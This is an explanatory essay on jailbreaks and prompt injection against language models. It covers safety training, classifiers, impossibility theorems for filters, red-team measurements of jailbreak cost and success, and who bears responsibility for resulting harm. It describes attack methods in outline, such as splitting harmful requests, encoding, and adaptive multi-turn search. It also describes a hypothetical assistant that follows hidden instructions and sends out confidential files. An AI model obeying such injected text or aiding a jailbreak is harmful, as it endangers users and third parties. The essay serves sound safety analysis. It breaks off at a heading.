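# Jailbreaks, developer control and responsibility for the harm that follows

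## What a jailbreak is and what responsibility requires

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write text and, increasingly, to act by running code or sending email. The companies that build these models, called developers, train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or breaking into computers. Often another company, the deployer, offers the model inside its own product. The user is the person who types the request. People keep finding inputs, called jailbreaks, that get past the refusals, and developers admit that they cannot rule this out. When someone is harmed as a result, it is unclear who should be held responsible. The answer depends on how the refusals work and on what must be true of people before they can fairly be held responsible.

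### How a model comes to refuse

In its first and longest round of training, a model learns to continue text on any subject. It learns to refuse later, through safety training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI does this for the models behind ChatGPT. In the first stage, a model receives a request together with OpenAI's written policy on that kind of request, reasons about what the policy allows, and answers. A second model discards the unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to reproduce the remaining reasoning and answers from the request alone.

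In the second stage, the model answers many requests, automated graders score the answers, and training reinforces the ones that scored well. For GPT-5 the score, or reward, was r = h × s, where h measures how helpful the answer is and s how well it keeps to the policy, each between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A curt refusal is safe but has a low h, so its reward is also low.

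Both stages adjust billions of numbers until the model refuses in cases like the training cases, without adding a rule to the program that tells it to decline certain subjects. The developer hopes that the pattern carries over to other cases, but it does not always. Yuan and colleagues asked an earlier OpenAI model, o3, for the same technical information in two wordings, one neutral and one that hinted at a bad purpose. The model answered the first in full and refused the second. They concluded that training on the user's apparent intent is brittle, which is why the newer method scores the content of the answer instead. In their comparisons, the newer method made answers safer when a request could serve good or bad ends, and about as safe as before when a request was openly malicious. The caution it produces is still a tendency learned from scored examples.

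*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) traced much of the effect of safety training in the models of that time to the first few words of a reply. A reply that opens with an apology naturally goes on to withhold the answer, so training could make a model look safe by changing little more than the opening. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examines the opposite error, refusing harmless requests, and links it to stock phrases in the training answers that make models react to surface cues. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three small, freely downloadable models. No method produced refusal that was spread across the network, preserved general ability and could be corrected with small edits. The largest commercial models may do better, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating current training as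 a reliable defence.

Developers also attack their own models and train them to resist the attacks that worked. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called adversarial training, as almost universal among leading models. Its weakness is that developers need a specific example of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new ones.

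Because training is imperfect, developers put further safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes those for Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic released the same underlying model to a few trusted partners as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, so part of what makes Fable 5 cautious lies outside the model. Access controls and later monitoring of usage add more layers. Layering safeguards so that another may work if one fails is called defence in depth.

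The classifiers are also learned systems, and they both miss harmful requests and block harmless ones. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably innocent, as a margin of safety. A fixed rule would do worse. According to Anthropic's account of these safeguards, much security work looks the same whether an attacker or a defender does it. The difference is who is doing the work and with whose permission, which the text of a request seldom shows.

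### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Most jailbreaks work only for a particular request or a small group of requests. Developers most fear universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across a wide range of forbidden requests.

How much a jailbreak matters also depends on what the user could have obtained without it. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks of its cybersecurity safeguards illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when (the example assumes) no other tool could, would rate as severe. A jailbreak that did the same today would rate zero, since every scanner detects the flaw. People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI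 Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real one.

Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak because the user does nothing wrong. An outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email or a shared document, and the model follows them. Microsoft's guidance distinguishes attacks by an authorised user, who wants more from the system than it should give, from attacks by a third party, who plants instructions in material the model reads. "Adversarial input" is the general term for both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Microsoft advises companies to assume that any model could be jailbroken and to limit the damage in advance.

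Three situations recur in the debate about responsibility. They differ in who breaks the safeguard and who suffers for it.

In the most familiar kind of jailbreak, a user breaks a model's safeguards and harms somebody else. For example, a user might get a model to write working attack code and use it against a hospital's computers. The user has obviously done wrong, and the dispute is over whether the developer shares the blame.

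The person who gets past the safeguards can also be the one harmed. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan it. According to Storyboard18, OpenAI answered that Adam had repeatedly bypassed the safety mechanisms and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months. ThePrint reported that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and accused the company of trying to find fault in everyone else, including Adam. The developer's defence and the family's complaint both start from the fact that a teenager could get round the safeguards.

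The remaining case is prompt injection. For example, an office worker asks an assistant to summarise their email. One message contains a stranger's hidden instruction, and the assistant follows it and sends confidential files to an outside address. This may harm the worker or the clients the files belong to. The worker broke no safeguard, and the stranger may never be found.

### What it takes to be responsible

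The word "responsible" has several meanings, and people switch between them when arguing about AI. In the weakest sense it means only that something was a cause, as when a storm is responsible for a flood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry distinguishes this from the moral sense, which concerns whether people stand in the right relation to their acts and the consequences to be accountable for them. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), an early and much-discussed paper on learning machines, allows two readings of the moral sense. On the first, responsible people should be able to explain, when asked, what they intended and believed, so responsibility is a duty to answer for what happened. On the second, they deserve reactions such as resentment, censure or praise, so responsibility for a bad outcome is moral blame.

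Legal liability to pay is separate from blame. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* lists both negligence and strict product liability among its claims. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability applies to harm caused whether or not reasonable care was taken, so a company can owe money without deserving blame. Conversely, Matthias points out that it still makes sense to ask who is morally responsible where the law finds nobody liable. Even without being to blame, a hospital may owe a family a full account of a death that no one there could have prevented.

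Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral blame. The control condition requires that what a person is blamed for was suitably under their control, which on one standard view means that they could have done otherwise. The knowledge condition requires that they knew, or should have known, what their act could bring about.

*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the knowledge condition with an accident. John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John pressed the button freely, so he had control, but if he took it for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. The excuse is weaker if his ignorance was his own fault, because he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. Most philosophers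 hold that such ignorance does not excuse him.

Accounts of responsibility differ on how much a person must have foreseen. Some require a belief that this kind of injury might follow. Others require only a belief that someone might get hurt, and many require only that the harm was reasonably foreseeable. This difference matters a good deal for AI, since a developer typically knows that some jailbreak will be found, but not which one or what it will be used for.

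### Matthias and the learning elevator

Matthias thought that learning machines would break the link between control and responsibility. With an ordinary machine, he argued, the maker transfers control to the operator through the operating manual. The operator is responsible for the result if the machine does what the manual describes, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't, just as a candle maker is responsible if a candle explodes. Matthias then imagines an elevator system in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money.

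1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had suitable control over it. That includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own way of working while it is in use. The elevator has altered its settings to fit the traffic it met.
3. The maker therefore could not have predicted or prevented this particular delay. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but Matthias holds that a statistic is no guarantee against a given error.
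4. The operator could not have prevented it either. Nobody can supervise sixteen elevators over ninety floors in real time.
5. So nobody had enough control, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. This is the responsibility gap: a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the work, so it must find some moral and legal way to deal with the gap.

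Unlike the elevator, a language model on sale today usually does not keep learning from each user; its parameters stay fixed until the developer changes them. But Matthias's second reason for unpredictability still applies. Nobody can read what a neural network has learned directly from the network, so its developers can only test it on inputs, and they cannot test every input. A more important difference is that a jailbreak involves a person who meant to get past the safeguard, whereas nobody was trying to make the elevator fail. That person may fill some or all of the responsibility gap.

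Matthias also treats knowledge as part of control, as step 1 shows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, most philosophers treat knowledge and control as separate conditions. If knowledge is part of control, a maker who could not foresee the particular failure lacked control and so is not responsible for it. If the conditions are separate, a maker might be unable to prevent every failure and still have known that failures of that kind would happen. Matthias concedes in a note that the maker might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warning of their dangers.

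In June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of its safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model from everyone until 1 July. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify a recall. It suspected that no provider could currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and had said so at launch. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

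Anthropic's admission can support either side. If no developer can build an unbreakable safeguard, then a developer whose safeguard breaks may lack the control that Matthias's first step requires. But a developer who announces at launch that the safeguard will probably be broken can hardly claim not to have known the risk, and chose to release the model anyway. Both arguments assume that unbreakable safeguards are impossible, although Anthropic wrote only that they are "probably impossible".

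## Whether complete robustness is mathematically possible

Several groups of researchers have tried to prove what Anthropic called probable. People often cite their theorems for three different claims: that no safeguard is certain to hold, that some attack can break every safeguard, and that every safeguard can be broken with little effort. A password shows how much these claims differ. Any password can be guessed, but a random one of 16 letters has about 4 × 10²² possibilities, and at a billion guesses a second it would take more than a million years to try them all. The owner has no guarantee that the password will hold, but the time needed to guess it is usually protection enough. The theorems on language models show at most that, under certain assumptions, some successful attack always exists, and none shows that every safeguard must be easy to break.

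### Bringing out a rare behaviour

Safety training usually makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether rare is good enough. They treat a model as a probability distribution P over texts and write it as a mixture of two parts:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here P₋ is an ill-behaved part, P₊ is a well-behaved part, and α is the weight of P₋ before anyone types a prompt. For a given behaviour, such as politeness, every sentence has a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good).

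The theorem needs three assumptions. The weight α must be greater than zero. The ill-behaved part must keep an average score at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. And the two parts must differ by at least a fixed amount β. This means that when the ill-behaved part writes a sentence, the logarithm of how much likelier that sentence is under P₋ than under P₊ averages more than β. Then, for any small ε, some prompt pushes the model's average score below γ + ε, and a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

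(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which part is generating the text. The odds heavily favour the well-behaved part at the start. Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved part multiplies that part's odds by roughly e^β, so after enough sentences the model continues as the ill-behaved part would. If α is two in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives about five sentences. Training that made the behaviour a million times rarer would add fewer than three more.

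Wolf and colleagues extended the result to some common defences. Each makes the attacker write more, but none guarantees that the attack will fail. If the developer places fixed instructions before every conversation, the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the developer generates n answers and picks the best-behaved one, the prompt must grow by (log n)/β, which is about one and a half sentences for a thousand answers and β = 5. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved part, so the attacker needs more text in total.

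They also tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a freely downloadable model from Meta, using a copy tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋. They estimated that about three sentences would be enough to make the model disagreeable, and its behaviour changed at a similar length.

The theorem assumes that a model can be divided into two parts, one of which persistently shows the unwanted behaviour. A popular summary, that a prompt can bring out anything a model has some chance of doing, leaves out this assumption. If a model had a one-in-a-billion chance of being rude in each sentence, regardless of what came before, no prompt could make rudeness more likely. Real models respond strongly to context, which makes the assumption plausible for them, but whether they divide in this way is an empirical question that Wolf and colleagues left to later work. Their theorem also covers only a model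 with fixed parameters, without the filters that developers put around it.

### Judging what a text means

A filter could instead check each answer before the user sees it. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons why a filter that judges meaning cannot be perfect.

One argument that complete robustness is impossible comes from the theory of computation. Language models write programs, so a filter would have to decide whether a program does something forbidden. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no method can answer such questions correctly for every program. The proof relies on an older result, that no method can tell for every program whether it will ever finish running. If a harmful action is added to the end of a harmless program, the new program does harm only if the original finishes. A filter that always judged harm correctly would therefore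 also reveal whether the original finishes, which no method can do for every program.

Rice's theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues concede that it does not strictly apply to real ones. The theorem also does not rule out a filter that judges nearly all programs correctly, or one that rejects every program it cannot verify.

Their next argument covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can put its answer into any reversible code the user specifies, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it. Under these assumptions, either every text is permissible or none is. Suppose a pancake recipe is permissible and some other text is not. Some code turns the forbidden text into the recipe. A filter that sees only the recipe cannot detect whether the user has that code, so it must forbid the recipe.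 The same reasoning applies to every other permissible text.

This argument is valid but proves less than it seems to. A code designed to turn one particular forbidden text into a pancake recipe must contain that text, so anyone who has the code already has the text and learns nothing from the model. Ordinary encryption doesn't require knowing the text in advance, but its output looks like gibberish, which a filter could refuse. Glukhov and colleagues also note that the strict result does not cover a filter that examines the request and the answer together.

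Their most practical point is that a user can get harmful content by asking for it in harmless parts. Ransomware, for example, locks a victim's files and demands payment, but each of its functions can have innocent uses. A user who requests the functions in separate conversations and then assembles them receives only permissible answers. Even a perfect check on each answer would fail to prevent this, because the harm comes from the combination. In the extreme case, two different permitted answers are enough, because a long enough series of them can encode any message, as dots and dashes do in Morse code, unless a check on the requests prevents it.

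A user who splits a request into parts usually has to know which parts are needed and how they fit together, and someone who knows that may need the model less. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the danger added by the model varies from case to case. They conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users, and stop looking for a perfect filter.

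### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a harmful instruction can be hidden in ordinary-looking text where a fast filter cannot find it. The proof relies on the filter using much less computation than the model, which is what developers want.

It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but take a set amount of computing to solve, even for someone with many computers working at once. Ball and colleagues used one that Ronald Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996, which requires computing

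f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large secret primes. The only known way to do this without the primes is to square r, then square the result, and so on t times. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can use a shortcut.

The theorem shows that for any source of varied innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. It does not address any particular commercial model. The proof encrypts a harmful instruction so that reading it requires solving a puzzle. Programs that generate text make random choices between words, and the proof uses the encrypted material to make those choices. The encrypted material looks random to anyone who has not solved the puzzle, so the resulting prompt looks ordinary. The filter does not have time to solve the puzzle, but the model can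 solve it and follow the instruction.

Ball and colleagues built their model to look for such puzzles and follow the instructions hidden in them, which they admit is contrived. A model that refused the instruction after decoding it would be safe from this attack. They reply that artificial weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, thieves used a seemingly far-fetched flaw to steal more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. The theorem does not cover filters as powerful as the model or filters that can examine its internal workings. Ball and colleagues' main conclusion is that safeguards outside the model cannot be enough.

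They proved a similar result for filters on answers, which holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. But in that proof, an answer counts as harmful because it contains a hidden puzzle, which is even further from ordinary cases of harm.

### Whether the discoveries of autumn 2026 weaken the proof

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms. This could matter for the squaring puzzle, because a filter that could quickly find the two primes from n could use the maker's shortcut. The statement does not settle whether that is now possible.

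If the squaring puzzle failed, others might replace it. Ball and colleagues point to puzzles based on lattices, mathematical structures that cryptographers also use to resist future quantum computers. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack is far beyond practical reach. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the foundations of those systems. Lattice puzzles therefore remain a credible fallback, although Ball and colleagues worked out their main proof for the squaring puzzle.

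OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 matters less here, because Ball and colleagues do not assume the hypothesis. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, explains that the new algorithm gives nothing new for many other hard problems. CIRG mentions slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation. A proof that P = NP would be far more damaging, because it would make time-lock puzzles impossible, but that question was still open when Fortnow wrote *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) on the same blog.

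If every time-lock puzzle failed, Ball and colleagues' theorem would lose its support, but that would not show that filters work. The results of Wolf and colleagues and of Glukhov and colleagues would still hold, because they use no cryptographic assumption.

### Newer theorems

Later work reaches similar conclusions by other routes. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) considers a network that should match one target on harmful inputs and a different target on harmless ones. It treats inputs as points in a continuous space and assumes that the functions involved are analytic. Analytic functions are so smooth that their values on any small region determine their values everywhere connected to that region. A network that matches the harmful-input target exactly on one region must therefore match it on the harmless region too, so no setting of its parameters meets both targets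 exactly. The proof does not establish how close a network could come to meeting both.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. No wrapper can remove every failure if it preserves usefulness and is continuous, meaning that it turns similar prompts into similar prompts. If preserving usefulness means leaving safe prompts unchanged, the wrapper must leave unchanged every prompt in a series of safe prompts that come ever closer to the boundary with unsafe ones. By continuity, it must also leave the prompt on the boundary unchanged. This argument does not rule out a filter that blocks prompts outright, because such a filter is not continuous.

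Two further papers start from Gödel's theorem that any reliable system of proof leaves some truths unproved. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) uses it to argue that no set of guardrails can be complete. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) combines it with Rice's theorem to work out when a judge of a model's outputs can be exact. These arguments show that no perfect checker exists for certain rules, but not how often a good checker would fail or whether an attacker could find its errors.

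### The price of an attack

Wolf and colleagues' formula comes closest to estimating the effort a jailbreak takes, but it gives the length of the prompt, not the work of finding it. Even a short prompt may be very hard to find, since there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. Finding one for Llama 2 was not hard, partly because Wolf and colleagues could download the model and tune a copy. Attackers on a closed commercial model lack that advantage. In Ball and colleagues' proof, the attacker does little work, but only against a model built to cooperate.

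Whether safeguards can be broken easily has to be tested for each model, because the answer can change. Developers can make jailbreaking harder by adding safeguards, but an attacker who succeeds may not end up with a less capable model. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, but the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest effort setting.

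### Refusing whatever is doubtful

A model that gives the same refusal to every request is impossible to jailbreak but useless. The theorems concern models that remain useful, so Ball and colleagues require the filter to let most innocent prompts through.

Glukhov and colleagues describe a less drastic version, in which the developer approves every possible request and answer in advance. A bank's chatbot might choose among 200 answers that staff have checked. This comes close to certainty, because nobody can type an unexpected instruction, but the model becomes little more than a lookup table. Checking combinations of answers also takes a lot of work, since five answers in a row allow 320 billion sequences.

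A general assistant cannot work from such a list, so its developer must decide how much doubt to tolerate. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter can stop all the malicious requests only by also blocking 1% of innocent ones. It then blocks about 1,000 innocent requests for each malicious one. The filter may also make people less safe, because, as *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* points out, a cautious rule may exclude something needed to prevent harm. For example, a filter that refuses security questions from both attackers and defenders can leave a hospital exposed.

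## How robust tested models are

Researchers measure how much work a jailbreak takes by attacking models themselves, which they call adversarial testing or red-teaming. The results differ greatly between companies and subjects. In a test published in July 2026, attacks that cost less than $300 to find succeeded against two leading models, while two others resisted all 1,500 attacks. Even so, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested.

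### Reading a success rate

Many tests report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. A low rate is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker can try again. If every attempt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each jailbreak attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. To keep the chance over 300 attempts to 5%, a developer would need to reduce the success rate per attempt to about one in 6,000.

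If the true success rate of a jailbreak were 0.3%, 1,000 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. Testers who see no successes in 1,000 attempts can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3%, but not that it is zero.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because an attacker may learn from each refusal and a developer may close the account of someone who keeps trying. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation, using 15 models whose parameters are private. In conversations, the attack success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the latter about what ten independent attempts would produce. The success rate of conversation attacks against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was 44.83 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on than with it off.

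An attack success rate also means little without the rate for an unprotected model facing the same attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) replayed a sample of attacks from a contest that Anthropic had run. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of them, probably because the contestants had changed the questions so much to get past the safeguards. Ordinary safety training lowered the rate to about 14%, so it had achieved very little here, even though 14% on its own might look like fairly good protection.

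Testers also have to agree on what counts as a successful jailbreak. The US government acted against Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a reported jailbreak. Willison (2026) cites the security researcher Kate Moussouris, who confirmed that the "jailbreak" consisted of asking the model to fix code. The researchers had given it code with known or planted flaws and asked for a security review. If the safeguards were never meant to stop such requests, this was not a jailbreak.

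### The effort of finding a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, measures how many hours of expert work it takes to jailbreak a model. The institute's testers pose as attackers and have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

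The institute tested two leading systems released six months apart, looking for a universal jailbreak that would produce answers about the misuse of biology. Jailbreaking the earlier system took ten minutes because a publicly known attack worked. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute does not name the systems, which may come from different companies, so the comparison does not show that any one developer improved 40-fold. The ten-minute result also shows that once an attack is public, others can look it up and reuse it with little effort until the developer fixes the weakness.

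In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Xander Davies said the team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on the biological requests its developer had chosen to guard against, and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Jailbreaking the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls expert time a rough measure, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer.

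More capable models are not much harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, the institute found that general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. It attributes most of the variation to how much companies invest in building and testing their defences.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in California, measured in dollars the effort needed to jailbreak a model. The team combined 67 known techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500. The forbidden requests covered five fields: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological or nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a field. To save money, the team ran the full set of requests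 only for attacks that had passed two smaller trials.

Automated graders judged the answers. On 600 answers that humans also labeled, the graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the jailbreak counts are probably too low.

Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 expert-guided attacks, 385 worked against Grok and 231 against Gemini. None of the 1,500 was a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

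Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two models, they could give only a lower bound of about $14,200, using the reasoning above about tests with no successes. These estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

The cost estimates also depend on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok for cyberattacks at $24. A stricter estimate, for an attacker who screens candidate jailbreaks cheaply and then confirms that one is reliable, is $206. The table shows the stricter estimates. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the team tried.

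| Field | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 |

Even the two weaker models resisted random search in biology. Grok's developer had made it more robust in that field. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology against the previous version, Grok 4.3, and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3, or did worse.

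Rohin Shah, who directs work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. His objection has some merit, since FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. But FAR.AI counted an attack only if it produced detailed answers to most of the requests in a dangerous field, which excludes trivial lapses. The objection also does not undermine the comparison between the four models, because all of them faced the same attacks. FAR.AI has since used these attacks to propose a minimum standard for safeguards, which could help in judging whether a developer took reasonable care.

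A more serious limit for the two models that did well is that Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which are revised repeatedly in response to what the model does, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-protected models. The $14,200 is therefore a lower bound for an attacker who searches at random, and a more skilled attacker might succeed for less.

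### What filters add

Anthropic has published the most detailed trials of its own safeguards. In January 2025 Sharma and colleagues reported two tests of its classifiers.

In the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 were active. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a successful jailbreak. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. One report seemed to, but a software error had let through up to 128 tokens (word fragments) of text after the classifier had flagged it. The prototype achieved this robustness while refusing about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate that no company would accept.

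In the second test, an improved version of the classifiers faced thousands of automatically generated attacks on questions about chemical weapons. The attacks' success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to less than 5% with them. The new version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation required by 23.7%. The attacks were prepared in advance, so the result does not show how the classifiers would fare against attackers who could study them and adapt.

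*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing of the 2025 design found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts. A failure counted as serious if one attack obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. Four of the attacks obtained answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours' work. The 2025 design checked requests and answers separately, and attackers had learned to disguise each so that neither looked harmful alone.

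The replacement filter reads each answer together with the request that led to it, so Glukhov and colleagues' argument about coded answers does not cover it. In a trial of the finished system, testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious failure, after 30 hours. No attack they found obtained half-detailed answers to all eight questions. During a month of real traffic, the system flagged only 0.05% of requests to be refused.

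The drop from 13 failures to one is weaker evidence of progress than it seems. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four serious failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounty between trials. The gain in efficiency is clearer. The new system needs about 3.5% of the computing the old one did, which makes it much easier for a company to keep the filter running on every conversation.

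The figure of one in 198,000 describes how rarely testers found a method that got the model to answer most of the questions. Putting it into the formula for repeated attempts would wrongly suggest that the model is nearly unbreakable, because someone who has such a method can use it again on other questions and pass it on.

### Attackers who adapt

Anthropic's own papers report that more determined attackers have got past its defences. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the new system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Zhu and colleagues tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that searches for a classifier's weaknesses by trial and error, on three models that Anthropic protects with classifiers. Between 92% and 100% of the 25 harmful biology requests they used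 got past the classifier.

This is consistent with the single failure in 198,000 attempts, because the contest measured how often human testers found a working method, while Zhu and colleagues measured how well a method worked after an automated search had found it. Their figure counts only what the classifier let through, so the model may have refused some of the requests. Even so, it shows that the best classifiers Anthropic had published results for did not stop an attacker who had the resources to run the search.

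A successful jailbreak can make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. But the loss shrinks as models improve, as the comparison of Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed, and Opus 4.6 lost just 2% of its performance under Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Across all the models and attacks, Zhu and colleagues found smaller losses on a test that mostly requires recalling biological facts (12.0%) than on one that requires hard reasoning (21.8%). In a preliminary experiment on a longer, multi-step task, the average loss was 40%. A jailbroken model may therefore still be worse at long projects, but Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this when arguing that a model is safe.

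Franco (2026) compared adaptive attacks with fixed ones in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. A freely available model without safety training wrote attacks on Anthropic's models for 7,826 harmful requests, ranging from harassment to malware. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges, from different companies, found the answer harmful. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, worked in at most 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on each of two models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. An adaptive search, which rewrote its prompts in up to three rounds, obtained a harmful answer for 8.5% of the requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of those to Fable 5.

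Most of these successes came early. Against Fable 5.1, the model that followed Fable 5, 364 of the search's 670 successes came in the first round. If every round had been an independent attempt with the same chance of success, each would have produced about a third of them. Some requests evidently succeed quickly and others rarely succeed at all, so the repeated-attempts formula overstates how much an attacker gains by persisting with a request that the model keeps refusing. The formula still applies to an attacker who doesn't mind which harmful request succeeds.

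### When a new version is weaker

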